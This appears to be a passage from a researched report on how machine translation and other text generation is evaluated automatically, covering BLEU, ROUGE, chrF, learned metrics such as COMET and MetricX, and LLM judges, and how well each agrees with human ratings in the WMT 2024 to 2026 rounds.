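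Probability can rank texts from one model in some cases. Among GPT-2's ordinary samples, the more probable ones were better on average, and among translations of a fixed length, the most probable was as good as the one from beam search. Ranking by probability fails across different lengths or at the very top of the range. A developer could use low probability to filter out gibberish, but the highest probability is not a reliable sign of the best answer.

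Loss is also limited as a way to rank models because developers change models after pretraining. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he also points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve problems and to behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss therefore measures a chat model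 only before this later training, and someone still has to judge the finished model's answers.

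## Word-overlap metrics and their record

Word-overlap metrics score the text a system has written, which next-token loss cannot do. The best known are BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for translation, ROUGE, which appeared in 2004 for summaries, and chrF, a 2015 metric that counts characters instead of words. All three take little compute, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same score. Researchers came to depend on them heavily. Slator, a translation-industry news site, reports that Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and criticised the reliance on BLEU over all other automatic metrics.

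### How the scores work

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, a rule that researchers call clipping. Without clipping, the output "did did did did" would match the reference "The drug did not improve symptoms" perfectly on single words. With it, only one of the four words counts. BLEU adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, so the precision for length n is

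pₙ = (clipped matches of length n) / (n-grams of length n in the output)

Precision alone would favour short output, because a system could write only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the total length of the output and r is the total length of the references (using the closest in length where a sentence has several), then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

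BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though most papers multiply it by 100.

The output "The drug did improve symptoms" drops the "not" from the reference. Its four precisions are 5/5, 3/4, 1/3 and 0/2, and its brevity penalty is 0.82. The single zero makes the whole product zero. This problem rarely occurs with a large test set, which nearly always contains some four-word matches. Programs that score single sentences usually replace the zeros with small numbers.

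*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example with a more ordinary score. The translation, about a prisoner on his way to the United States, begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". Of its 18 tokens, counting punctuation, 15 count as matches against the four references. "When" and "taken" occur in no reference, and the second comma isn't counted because no reference has more than one. The translation also matches 10 of 17 two-token sequences, 5 of 16 three-token sequences and 3 of 15 four-token sequences. One reference also has 18 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is 0.42.

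ROUGE originally measured recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the summary, but papers now usually report F1, which combines recall with precision. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ROUGE-1, F1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the two texts. "The drug did improve symptoms" shares five words with the six-word reference, so it scores 10/11, or 0.91. "Patients felt no better on the medicine" shares only "the", so it scores 2/13, or 0.15.

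chrF compares runs of one to six characters and ignores spaces. It averages precision P and recall R over the six lengths, and its standard version combines them as

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives recall more weight. A wrong ending costs only part of a word's credit, so chrF suits languages in which words take many forms.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
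| The drug did improve symptoms | 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Patients felt no better on the medicine | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Every metric that scores the two sentences differently gives the false one the higher score. ROUGE-1 gives all words equal weight, so leaving out "not" lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out "the". In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) measured the same weakness in chrF by altering references in three languages and rescoring the same translations. Adding or removing a negation, which reverses what the reference asserts, lowered chrF by an average of 5.3 points out of 100. Scattering typing errors through the reference lowered it by 19.7. The size of the drop depends on how many characters change, and adding or removing a negation changes very few.

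### Different translations with the same score

BLEU also allows a lot of rearrangement, because it considers word order only within n-grams. Callison-Burch and colleagues cut the translation about the prisoner wherever two neighbouring tokens do not form a pair found in the references. This gives eight pieces, which can be shuffled without losing a match. They can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". The two words that match no reference could also be replaced with any others, such as "black" and "helicopters", which Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest, without lowering the score.

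Callison-Burch and colleagues accept that this part of their argument is theoretical, since real systems do not shuffle their output. The number of equivalent orders also falls as a translation gets closer to a reference. But the calculation shows that a higher BLEU score does not guarantee a better translation, and they found the same problem in real output. Two systems translated an Arabic sentence about an Iranian minister's refusal to attend a conference. The first translation matched the references on 27 single words and 10 four-word runs, and the second on 24 and 12. BLEU scores them about the same. The first failed to say that the minister was staying away, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. The second said "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and the judges gave it 5 and 4.

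### The record in translation

BLEU's developers tested it on Chinese news translated into English by three commercial programs and two people. They reported that its scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of people who knew only English and at 0.96 with those of bilingual raters. But each correlation comes from only five data points, and the difference between professional translators and the software of 2002 was large. A wide gap can produce a high correlation by itself, as the invented systems in the first section showed.

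In the 2005 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), seven entries translated Arabic news into English, and judges scored them from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency. The entry that the judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Excluding that entry raised R², the square of Pearson's correlation, from 0.14 to 0.87 between BLEU and adequacy, and from 0.002 to 0.742 between BLEU and fluency.

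English speakers had produced the odd entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from phrases seen in training text. These systems had learned from the same texts, and most of their developers had also tuned them to raise BLEU. People who edit for sense often choose words that the references lack, so BLEU underrated the human-edited entry, which differed most from the others.

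One unusual entry is weak evidence, so Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test with Systran, which translates by hand-written rules. They trained statistical systems on different amounts of French–English parliamentary text and picked a weak one, trained on 1/64 of the data, because its BLEU score was slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from Systran, the weak system and a fully trained one. Systran had the lowest BLEU score of the three, but the ratings showed that the score vastly underestimated its quality. Both cases suggest that BLEU comparisons are safer between systems that work in similar ways.

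In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter asked whether such failures were typical. Reiter searched a large archive of language-technology papers by title and collected every correlation between BLEU and human evaluation that covered at least five systems or five texts, which gave 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed the standard for judging them from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute such as viral load instead of how long patients live. Correlations of 0.85 or more counted as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and 0 to 0.70 as low.

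Most correlations were medium or high only when the study compared whole translation systems. For single translations, agreement was poor. Even for whole systems, a researcher who knew the language pair, the type of text and the method of human ranking could not have predicted whether BLEU would work. The review includes BLEU's correlation with human rankings of news translation in ten WMT rounds, from 2007 to 2016. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English, and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. The later figures are mostly higher, perhaps partly because of the change from Spearman's to Pearson's correlation in 2014, but the English-to-German correlation had already moved from −0.43 to 0.83 while Spearman's was in use.

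Reiter also doubted the human ratings used in these comparisons. Every study had collected them in an artificial setting, from paid workers or the researchers themselves, and none had measured a system's effect on people who used it in real life. Only one paper compared system-level BLEU scores with success at a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. So even a high correlation in the review means that BLEU scores match raters' judgments, and is weak evidence of how useful the text is.

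### Summaries, dialogue and other tasks

A translation can be worded in many ways, but it has to express one meaning. In most other tasks the content can vary too, so a single reference covers a much smaller share of the good answers. In conversation, "I went hiking" and "Nothing much, I was ill" are both good replies to a question about someone's weekend, and they share one word. In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics on dialogue, asking volunteers to rate replies to Twitter conversations and to technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. The metrics correlated very weakly with the ratings on Twitter and not at all on Ubuntu. The Ubuntu result suggests that the number of valid answers doesn't explain everything, since a technical question presumably has fewer of them than small talk does.

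Reiter found poor correlations with human judgment for systems that describe facts from a database, even though the content of such texts is fixed. The correlations were poor both for whole systems and for single texts. Novikova and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 with three systems that described restaurants and hotels. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on metrics, explains that the overlap scores in that study could identify bad systems but had trouble telling medium quality from high. Shimorina's sentence-level correlations are among the better ones for this task, though pooling outputs for different inputs may have inflated them.

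In simplification, where a system rewrites a text so that more people can read it, the system can score well on word overlap by changing nothing. Suppose the source is "The physician administered the medication after dinner" and the reference changes only "administered" to "gave". The unchanged source matches six of the reference's seven words. "The doctor gave the medicine after dinner" matches five, although it is the easiest of the three to read. In 2018, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport examined BLEU on this task, particularly for splitting long sentences into shorter ones. Where systems split sentences, BLEU had little or no correlation with ratings of grammar and meaning, and it often correlated negatively with ratings of simplicity.

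Summarisation has a longer and more confusing record. ROUGE's developers validated it on news summaries from 2001 to 2003, where it correlated well with human judgments at the system level. Later studies disagreed about which version to use. According to Oliva and colleagues, a 2013 comparison on news by Rankel and colleagues found ROUGE-1 the weakest version and ROUGE-4 the strongest. In 2017 Peyrard and colleagues found ROUGE-1 the best on another dataset. For summaries of scientific articles, Cohan and Goharian preferred ROUGE-3. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether researchers should report the customary version.

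Oliva and colleagues cite findings that overlap metrics correlate better with human judgment when documents are easy to summarise, and worse as summaries use more words that are not in the source. The versions of ROUGE also disagree more about highly rated summaries than about poor ones. On SummEval, ROUGE-1 ranked about 72% of system pairs in the same order as the human raters, but most of that agreement came from pairs that were far apart.

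The table sets out the conditions that go with better and worse agreement.

| Condition | Better agreement | Worse agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translation systems: BLEU correlations mostly 0.70 or above | Systems that write from data: mostly below 0.70 |
| Level of comparison | Whole translation systems: mostly 0.70 or above | Single translations: mostly below 0.70 |
| Gap in quality | All pairs of systems in REALSumm: ROUGE-1 tau of 0.73 | Pairs within half a ROUGE-1 point: tau of 0.0 |
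| Type of system | Six similar NIST entries: R² of 0.87 | The same six and one edited by people: R² of 0.14 |

None of these comparisons isolates a single cause. Studies of different tasks also use different raters, references and numbers of systems, and the gap in quality affects the result in all of them. The evidence on quality gaps is the firmest because that comparison uses the same summaries, references and raters throughout.

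### What BLEU was for

Much of this criticism concerns uses that BLEU was not designed for. Its developers wanted a quick check that would let researchers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" without waiting for human ratings. They meant it for frequent tests of a system under development, scored over a whole corpus, where errors on single sentences can cancel out.

BLEU works better on successive versions of one system because they tend to share the same scoring errors. Suppose a program's use of synonyms lowers its BLEU score by three points. If the next version uses synonyms in the same way, both scores are three points too low and the difference between them is still correct. If the program is compared with one that chooses words differently, the three points remain in the comparison as an error. Callison-Burch and colleagues accept BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system and for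 comparing systems that use similar methods. Reiter likewise concludes that the evidence supports BLEU as a diagnostic tool for translation, but not as the main evidence in a published paper.

This defence has limits even during development. An improvement may be too rare to noticeably change a BLEU score. If a system drops "not" in one sentence in a hundred and sentences average 20 words, repairing every case adds one matching word in about 2,000. BLEU also does not count some improvements, such as a better synonym. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that researchers had already abandoned good ideas for this reason. They suggested using human ratings to re-evaluate work on grammar and ambiguous words that had failed to raise BLEU.

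Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 WMT data to work out two thresholds for differences in BLEU. A gap of 0.87 points gives 80 per cent confidence that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant. A gap of 3.0 points gives the same confidence that human ratings also significantly favour the same system. For chrF the two thresholds are 0.66 and 2.8. A researcher who reports a gain of 1.5 BLEU with a significance test has therefore probably shown that the score really rose, but not that readers would notice. The thresholds combine 14 language pairs and many unrelated systems, so a smaller gain might be meaningful between two versions of the same system.

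### When the reference is the weaker translation

An overlap metric scores a translation by its similarity to a human reference, so a translation that improves on the reference scores lower than a copy of it. This mattered little while human translators were clearly better than machines. Kim and colleagues checked whether humans are still better, using WMT's MQM campaigns, in which raters mark errors in both the human reference and each system's output. A human reference had the best score in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The scores below are average error penalties per segment, so lower is better.

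| 2024 campaign | Reference's rank | Reference's penalty | Best system's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first reference | 9th of 19 | 2.23 | 1.69 |
| English–German, second reference | 6th of 19 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

Over the three years, raters marked at least one error in 19 to 87 per cent of the reference segments, depending on the campaign. Strict raters explain part of that range, since the two campaigns with the highest shares also had the most errors marked in the systems' output. Usually only one rater saw each segment, and the Japanese–Chinese gap is small. The English–Spanish result is harder to dismiss, because the reference's penalty was more than four times that of the best system, GPT-4.

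In the 2025 round, the human reference translation ranked first, with no ties, in five language pairs, including English–Icelandic and English–Estonian. It ranked only ninth to eleventh of 19 in English–Russian, eleventh to thirteenth of 19 in English–Chinese and ninth to twelfth of 21 in Czech–German. Lavie and colleagues used this contrast to see which metrics depend on a good reference. They subtracted each metric's average system-level agreement in the first group of language pairs from its average in the second.

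| Metric | Reads the reference | Change with poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1, which compares word meanings by neural network | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
| COMET-22, a learned metric | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | −0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | No | +0.199 |

The language pairs in the two groups differ in more than their references. Llama's large gain must come from those other differences, because it did not use references. These differences could also explain part of the drop for BLEU and chrF. But every metric that matches words or their meanings to the reference fell by about 0.15, and no other metric fell by more than 0.043, so poor references are the most likely cause of most of the drop. Despite this weakness, chrF did well overall in the 2025 round.

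REBEAL tests the same dependence under controlled conditions. Kim and colleagues took 705 English segments with carefully revised translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged each translation in one of seven ways. They scored the same system output against the clean and damaged versions, and counted how often the damaged one gave the higher score. This should almost never happen with a sound metric, since native speakers who saw samples of both versions preferred the clean one in 99.8 per cent of cases. For six of the seven kinds of damage, the damaged version gave the higher chrF score in at most 6 per cent of segments.

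Names were the exception. When a language model replaced the people, places and organisations in a reference with others of the same type, chrF rose in 98 per cent of segments, by 43 points on average. BERTScore, which compares neural representations of words, rose in 95 per cent. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems by chrF, the swaps also changed the order of 6 to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, depending on the language.

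A rise of 43 points is odd, because a wrong name in an otherwise unchanged reference should lower the overlap. If a translation reads "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" and the reference changes to "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited", only three of the five words still match. The rise also shrank as more names changed, from 49 points at the lowest level to 33 at the highest, although one would expect it to grow if the names caused it. In the German example that Kim and colleagues print, the version with the swapped name also rewords the rest of the sentence, so some of the rise probably comes from new wording that happened to be closer to the systems' translations. The result is good evidence that chrF can give a high score despite a wrong name, but weak evidence that a wrong name raises the score in 98 per cent of cases.

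Wrong names do occur in real references. In the three campaigns that labelled them separately, they made up 2.6, 7.4 and 14.7 per cent of the references' errors, and 87 per cent of the affected segments had only one wrong name. To test the effect of ordinary reference errors, Kim and colleagues used the 2024 English–German data, which has two human translations of each segment. They treated the second translation as a system's output, kept the 288 segments in which raters had found no error in it, and scored it against the first. The second translation's average chrF was 59.9 where the first was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was not, although raters had judged the second equally good in both groups.

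Reference errors may not explain all of that difference. COMETKiwi, a learned metric that reads only the source and the translation, also gave lower scores in the second group, so those segments may be harder or differ in other ways. Better references can help, though someone has to write them for every new test set. Oliva and colleagues cite a study of GPT-3's news summaries in which replacing the original references with ones by freelance writers brought ROUGE-L closer to human ratings of factual faithfulness.

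## Metrics trained to predict human ratings

BLEU gives a translation no credit for "relieve" where the reference has "improve". Many newer metrics use neural networks to try to correct this. Some compare the meanings of words instead of their spelling, others are trained on the human ratings that WMT has collected over the years, and the most recent prompt a general language model for a score. For several years these metrics clearly agreed with raters better than word-overlap metrics did, but in 2025 chrF outperformed most of them.

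### Comparing words by meaning

BERTScore, published in 2020, still needs a reference. A language model turns each token of the output and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence. Vectors that point in nearly the same direction have a cosine similarity close to 1. For each output token, BERTScore finds the most similar reference token, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Matching each reference token to the output in the same way gives the recall. With output tokens y₁ to yₘ and reference tokens x₁ to xₙ,

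P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reference is again "The drug did not improve symptoms". Suppose that identical words have a similarity of 1, "relieve" and "improve" have 0.8, and the closest match for "not" among the other words has 0.5. BERTScore then gives "The drug did not relieve symptoms" 0.967 and the false "The drug did improve symptoms" 0.957. ROUGE-1 ranks the false sentence higher, at 0.91 against 0.83. But BERTScore's margin is tiny, and if the similarity of "relieve" and "improve" were 0.7, the false sentence would score higher there too.

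YiSi-1 works on the same principle but gives rarer words more weight. Neither metric is trained on human ratings, so neither can learn from them that losing "not" is worse than losing most other words.

### Regression on human ratings

COMET can learn this in principle, because its developers train it on translations that people have rated. It reads the source, the translation and the reference. A multilingual network converts each text into a single vector, and a smaller network compares the vectors and produces a score. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error over N rated translations,

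(1/N) × Σ (predicted score − human score)²

COMET-22, the version that WMT uses as a standard of comparison, learned mainly from Direct Assessment ratings from the 2017 to 2019 rounds.

MetricX, from Google, follows the same approach with a larger network. According to Lavie and colleagues, its developers built the 2025 version from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They first trained it on Direct Assessment ratings, rescaled to remove differences between raters. They then trained it on a mixture of MQM scores and Direct Assessment ratings, which were converted to MQM's range of 0 to 25 but not adjusted for differences between raters. Each training example included a label for the type of score, so the metric could learn to predict either.

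Regression uses anything in the input that helps predict the ratings. If fluent translations usually received high ratings in the training data, a metric can reduce its error by rewarding fluency without checking the meaning. Its error on similar data does not show whether it checks meaning or only rewards fluency.

### Scoring without a reference

A reference-free metric uses only the source and the translation, so developers can apply it to text that has no human translation. COMETKiwi, the best-known example, passes both texts together through a multilingual network and predicts the human rating from the output. It is otherwise trained in much the same way as COMET.

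Leaving out the reference protects a metric from bad references, but it usually costs some accuracy. In 2025, MetricX-25 agreed with raters at 0.727 for systems and 0.539 for segments when it had references, and at 0.681 and 0.524 without them. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, went from 0.846 and 0.549 to 0.833 and 0.499. (These figures use the measures from the first section, soft pairwise accuracy for systems and the share of correctly judged pairs for segments.)

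A metric can also judge a translation by comparing it with other translations of the same source. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained a reference-free metric to predict which of two translations is better and by how much. The training also encouraged the predicted difference to change sign when the two translations were swapped. On the 2024 WMT data, PEAR did better than otherwise matched metrics that score one translation at a time.

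UvA-MT, an entry in the 2025 round, used no human ratings. It scored each translation by the average probability that a version of Gemma 3 assigned to the translation's tokens. UvA-MT's developers had first adjusted the model so that this probability would follow estimated quality. UvA-MT got 0.466 for systems and 0.464 for segments. A control that was not given the translations got 0.509 for systems, so even the adjusted probability was a poor guide to which system was better.

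### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs a prompt but no training on ratings. A typical prompt names the two languages, includes the source and the translation, and asks for a score from 0 to 100, often after asking the judge to list errors. If "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", a good judge should notice the wrong language and pronoun and give a low score. In 2025, the WMT organisers ran 12 general language models with the same prompt, modelled on ESA, without references or worked examples.

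Other teams used more elaborate methods. mr7.2.1, a judge from Charles University in Prague, gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on seven aspects, such as accuracy and fluency, before giving an overall score. Microsoft's GEMBA-v2 uses GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1. It scored 0.533 on segments, while GPT-4.1 with the organisers' prompt scored 0.489. Performance therefore depends a lot on the prompt and on how a program turns the model's answer into a score.

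### From 2024 to 2025

In 2024, learned metrics led the WMT results. MetricX-24-Hybrid averaged 0.721 over the system and segment levels, compared with 0.589 for BLEU. In 2025, MetricX-25 averaged 0.621 and BLEU 0.657. The test changed each year, so the lower score does not mean that MetricX got worse. The table includes 2026, for which WMT also changed the references and the human ratings.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
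|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs in the main averages | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Human ratings | MQM | ESA for 12 pairs, MQM for 2 | Contrastive ESA |
| Segments | Single sentences | Paragraph-like | Several sentences |
| References | Human translations | Human translations | Machine translations that people corrected or software selected |
| Segment-level measure | Share of pairs judged correctly, including ties | The same | Correlation of score differences |

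Comparisons within a year are safer, since all metrics then face the same test. These are the main results for 2025.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, an o3 judge | Source and reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
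| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three ranks for segments. Their lead was small, with chrF judging only 1.5 more pairs in 100 correctly than COMET-22. chrF's 0.08 lead at the system level was more surprising. LLM judges led for systems but mostly did poorly on segments. TASER-Ref, an LLM judge that uses references, had the best average of all and came close to chrF on segments, so the lack of references probably explains part of the other judges' weakness.

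Small improvements were also no easier to confirm with the newer scores. The organisers' threshold for a statistically significant change in the score is 0.0041 for COMET-22 and 1.5 points for GPT-4.1. Their threshold for a gap that human ratings would also confirm is about four times as large, at 0.017 for COMET-22 and 6.1 points for GPT-4.1. The ratio for chrF is similar.

### Possible reasons for chrF's success

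Lavie and colleagues offer several explanations and say that more analysis is needed. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts. The segments were longer, which left fewer of them in each language pair. The round also covered more languages, and translation quality varied more widely.

Length may be a problem for COMET-22, which was trained on ratings of shorter texts. Another entry, SEGALE-QE, partly tests this by dividing long texts into sentences, matching each translated sentence to its source, and scoring each pair with MetricX. This should help if length is the main difficulty. On the 14 language pairs with references, SEGALE-QE scored 0.654 for systems, below the 0.681 of the reference-free MetricX-25. On the two pairs without references, it scored higher than MetricX-25, at 0.632 against 0.594. Sentence matching can introduce its own errors, so these results neither confirm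 nor rule out an effect of length.

Lavie and colleagues note that metrics trained on past ratings do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and tend to give low and more variable scores in languages with little data. Scores that are uniformly too low for one language do not change the ranking of systems within it, but the extra variation can. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, found a similar weakness with an unfamiliar subject. They report agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics on chemical texts, compared with 0.96 among the human raters. They recommend comparing a metric's agreement with the agreement between raters, because raters may also agree more on some kinds of text than on others. chrF has no training data, so it does not depend on past ratings.

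Overlap metrics such as chrF are best at separating systems that are far apart in quality, so the wide range of quality would suit chrF. But it should also make the task easier for learned metrics, so it doesn't by itself explain why chrF gained more.

The selection of texts may also have favoured chrF. To save effort, raters scored only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. The translations of these texts share fewer characters with one another, which gives chrF more differences to detect. This could have raised its agreement with the raters, but measuring by how much would require ratings of the other half.

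Lavie and colleagues ruled out their choice of system-level measure as the reason COMET-22 scored below chrF. When they replaced soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy, chrF scored 0.783 and COMET-22 scored 0.701, both almost unchanged. COMET-22's deficit is partly explained by the fact that some translation systems were tuned on metrics, but it remained slightly behind chrF after the organisers removed those systems.

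### Metrics that see only half the evidence

The 2025 round included two controls called sentinel metrics. Their developers trained both on WMT ratings, but sentinel-src reads only the source and sentinel-cand reads only the translation, so neither has the information needed to judge a translation fairly. If either does well, a metric can score well on the test without checking whether the translation matches the source.

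Sentinel-src can at best learn how hard a text is to translate. It gives every translation of the same source the same score, so it agrees with a rater on a pair of translations only when the rater also scored them equally. Its segment-level result of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the raters tied. Its result could be much higher if the organisers pooled translations of different sources instead of comparing only translations of the same one.

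Sentinel-cand's result is more troubling because the metric sees only the translation. It cannot detect that "I don't speak Spanish!" is a mistranslation, since the sentence is good English. Yet it scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 0.489 and COMETKiwi at 0.484. Some of this success is legitimate, since a garbled or unnatural translation is bad whatever the source was. But COMETKiwi also uses the source and did no better, as one would expect if it relied mainly on how the translation reads. The similar scores don't prove this, because the two metrics may be right about different pairs. However, sets of deliberately difficult examples that researchers contributed to the 2025 round also showed that current metrics are susceptible to text that is fluent but irrelevant to the source.

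For whole systems, sentinel-cand scored only 0.572, far below GPT-4.1's 0.849. A judge that ranks systems so well must be using more than fluency, so its poor segment-level result is most likely due to ties. Raters tied 19.3 per cent of pairs, so a metric that ordered every pair at random and never gave a tie would be right on half of the remaining 80.7 per cent, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352 on segments, and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B both scored 0.368, yet all three ranked systems well, which they could hardly do if they ordered single translations worse than chance. But a judge that often gives two different translations the same round number, such as 85, will get every such pair wrong if the raters separated it. Averaging over many segments removes most of these ties, which would explain why the same judges do much better on systems.

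### Output in the wrong language

Some translation systems in 2025 wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. They produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri (a language of northern India and Nepal), and Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. Raters often gave such translations very low scores. Lavie and colleagues tested whether they could use metrics to find the catastrophic ones, defined as those with an ESA score below 10.

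For each metric, they chose the threshold that worked best and flagged every translation scoring below it. They measured success by F1, which is high only if most flagged translations are catastrophic and most catastrophic ones are flagged. For comparison, they calculated how well a second human rater found the translations that the first had scored below 10.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
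|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Sentinel-cand | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The last row shows that the Arabic results are weak. Sentinel-src has no information about the translations, so it can do little better than flag all of them. If a share p of translations is catastrophic, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), and an F1 of 76 per cent corresponds to a p of about 61 per cent. Most of the Arabic translations were therefore catastrophic by the raters' standard, and Claude 4, at 77 per cent, barely improved on flagging them all. Every metric's score is also inflated, because the organisers used the human ratings to choose the thresholds, whereas a developer without ratings would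 have to guess them.

Part of the problem is that COMETKiwi receives the source and the translation but not the language the customer wanted, so a faithful translation into Modern Standard Arabic may look good to it. A reference in the right dialect should help, but COMET-22, which uses references, did worse than COMETKiwi in all three languages. chrF's result for Serbian is odd because text in Latin script shares almost no letters with a Cyrillic reference. The averages may hide some peculiarity in the ratings or the references.

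In Estonian, Icelandic and Russian, the second rater reached only 24, 46 and 13 per cent. GPT-4.1 came within a percentage point of the second rater in Estonian, and several metrics did as well or better in Icelandic and Russian. We can learn little about the metrics from these results, because the raters disagreed about which translations in those languages were catastrophic.

The faulty systems reached the human evaluation because the organisers' automatic filter had found no major problem with them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which gave the automatic results, described human evaluation as more reliable and said it would replace the automatic ranking.

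### The 2026 round

For 2026, WMT replaced the segment-level measure with Pairwise Difference Pearson, from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025). The measure takes many pairs of translations, each pair from the same source, and computes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores within each pair. It then calculates Pearson's correlation between the two sets of differences. Like the older measure, it never compares translations of different sources, but it also takes the size of each difference into account.

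This change penalizes judges less for giving ties. Suppose raters score three translations 90, 80 and 40, and a judge scores them 85, 85 and 40. The older measure gives the judge 0.67 because it orders two of the three pairs correctly. The correlation between the raters' score differences and the judge's, counting each pair in both directions, is 0.98, because the raters gave similar scores to the two translations that the judge tied.

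*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from the WMT organisers' findings. These results cover eight language pairs that WMT had asked all participants to prioritise, including Czech–German, English–Estonian and English–Northern Sámi.

| Metric | Segments | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
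| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| gemba-poly, a Llama 3.3 70B judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The best LLM judges now led at both levels, by much more on segments than systems. The models had improved since GPT-4.1, but the new measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, probably accounts for some of the apparent progress. Scoring the 2025 judges with the new measure, or the 2026 judges with the older one, would separate the two effects.

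chrF still had a higher average than COMET-22, though COMET-22 was slightly ahead on segments. This is a poor result for a metric trained on human ratings, but COMET-22 was four years old by then and its training data older still. xCOMET XXL, a later and much larger relative that also marks errors, did worse than either. The new references may have affected chrF as well. If a reference is a corrected version of one system's output, it will share more wording with that system, and chrF may overrate it.

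The LLM judge gemba-poly averaged 0.697, below both chrF and COMET-22, although the Tencent team concludes that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics. Model size is unlikely to fully explain this result, since the organisers titled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

More detailed instructions made little difference to a strong judge. The Tencent team's TransRubric prompts a model to check a translation against a list of criteria, record the type and severity of each error, and then give a score from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, TransRubric scored 0.744 for segments and 0.920 for systems, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the same model in the organisers' table.

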